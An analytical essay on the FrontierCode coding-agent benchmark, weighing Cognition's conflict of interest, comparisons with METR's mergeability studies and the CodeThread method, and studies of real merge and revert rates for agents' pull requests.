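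Scores on other websites don't provide an independent check. Epoch AI, for example, takes its FrontierCode figures from Cognition's leaderboard data. The figures can show that Cognition has reported its results consistently, but not that it graded the patches correctly.

Publishing the retired version 1.1 tasks would be a sensible compromise. Contamination would do little harm now, provided Cognition doesn't reuse the tasks. Researchers could examine the rubrics, rerun the grader and ask maintainers about disputed blockers. They would learn whether Cognition's methods produce fair tasks, though they would still know little about the new ones.

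### Cognition's own models

Cognition grades its own models alongside its competitors'. At launch, one Hacker News commenter took the poor score of SWE-1.6, Cognition's model at the time, as proof of honesty, since a company that wanted to rig a benchmark would presumably have given its own model a better score.

That defence has since weakened, because SWE-2 came close to the leaders on version 1.1. SWE-2 then fell on version 2.0, which doesn't look like favouritism either, but SWE-2.1 was back within six points of the top a month later.

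Cognition could have an advantage on FrontierCode without rigging it. Ben Pan and Carlo Baronio helped create the benchmark and are also the first authors listed on Cognition's announcement of SWE-1.7. People who know in detail what a grader rewards can build training tasks that reward the same things, without using any tasks from the test. Other companies have only the published description to work from.

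The results for SWE-2 show no sign of such an advantage. Cognition's training raised Kimi K3's score by 5.8 points on FrontierCode, and by similar amounts on three benchmarks Cognition didn't write: 4.5 on DeepSWE, 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. If the training had suited FrontierCode in particular, the gain there should have been clearly larger than the others.

The conflict of interest also affects choices that are harder to check, such as what the benchmark measures. FrontierCode gives no credit for asking good questions. This may well reflect an honest view of where coding agents are heading, but it also suits Cognition, which sells an agent meant to work alone. Having an outside group run the benchmark would reduce suspicion about individual scores, but it wouldn't change what Cognition chose to measure.

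### Whether FrontierCode was the first of its kind

METR had measured mergeability twice before FrontierCode, although Lu and colleagues call FrontierCode "the first benchmark to measure code mergeability". METR's 2025 study used categories close to FrontierCode's: core behaviour, tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality. A patch counted as mergeable only if it had no fault in any of them, much as a FrontierCode patch must clear every blocker.

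METR's studies relied on people to read each patch, so every new model would need a new round of reviews. FrontierCode turns maintainers' criteria into a grader that can run thousands of times. It may well be the first benchmark to do this for merge decisions, and that is a real contribution. But an automated grader also needs a blind test, because it has to predict what maintainers would decide, whereas METR's reviewers gave their decisions directly.

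The launch post also advertises the "first-ever benchmark measuring code quality", which is much harder to defend. Quality has many meanings, and other researchers have measured it in ways that don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), from the same month as FrontierCode, introduces a method called CodeThread that tests whether code is easy to build on. It uses pairs of changes to the same project:

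1. Either a person or an agent writes the first change.
2. An agent then makes a second change on top of it.
3. The benchmark's tests determine whether the final code resolves the issue.

The second task is the same in both cases, so if agents succeed less often when an agent wrote the first change, that code was harder to maintain, at least for another agent. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which style is better.

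Researchers could use this approach to check FrontierCode's blockers. For the `LOG_WARNING()` requirement, they could ask agents to modify both Opus 4.8's patch and the maintainer's version so that all warnings go to a file, then count how often some of the warning text still appears on the screen. If agents nearly always noticed and fixed the stray lines, the requirement would look more like a preference than a reason to block a merge.

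CodeThread's tests, like other tests, can miss faults, and a single follow-up task shows only one of the ways code can cause problems later. CodeThread also can't determine whether a human maintainer would have accepted the first change.

### How often projects merge agents' real pull requests

Agents have now submitted tens of thousands of pull requests to open-source projects, so researchers can look at what maintainers really did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 33,596 of them, of which projects merged 71.5%:

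| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | about 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% |

Codex supplied almost two-thirds of the pull requests and raised the overall average. If the five agents were weighted equally, the average rate would be about 61%.

Even that is higher than any model's score on FrontierCode 2.0, but the two numbers measure different things. Real pull requests include a lot of easy work. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. People also choose which jobs to give an agent and can discard a bad result before anyone else sees it. A merged pull request may have gone through several revisions, while FrontierCode grades only the first version.

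Many of these merges can't have involved much review after submission. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compares performance improvements by agents and people. Projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the human ones. The median time to merge was under two minutes (0.03 hours) for agents and 2.65 hours for people. Some users had probably checked the code before opening the pull request and some may simply have trusted it, but neither is like the scrutiny a FrontierCode patch gets.

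A merge also doesn't prove that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen improved performance on their main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made it worse. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. For 17 of the 28 fixes with comparable tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code. Those tests therefore gave no evidence that the code had become faster, though this is normal for correctness tests in performance work.

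FrontierCode is therefore right not to treat every past merge as a correct answer. Ideally, its grader would predict what a maintainer would decide after checking the code carefully, which is a stricter standard than busy maintainers apply. Real merge rates can't validate these predictions because they mix careful decisions with careless ones.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 pull requests for 90 days after they were merged. Projects reverted (undid) Codex's changes at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Files that Claude Code had changed needed much less follow-up work per changed line than files that people had changed.

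Reverts are a useful signal because they show that someone decided the project was better off without the change. Less follow-up work is ambiguous, since it could mean that the code was good or that it was in a part of the project nobody uses. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) points out that studies of how long agents' code lasts have reached conflicting conclusions, but differed in which files they included and how long they followed them. None of the studies reports what its result would have been under the others' choices, so it's unclear whether their conclusions would still conflict if they had all measured the same way.
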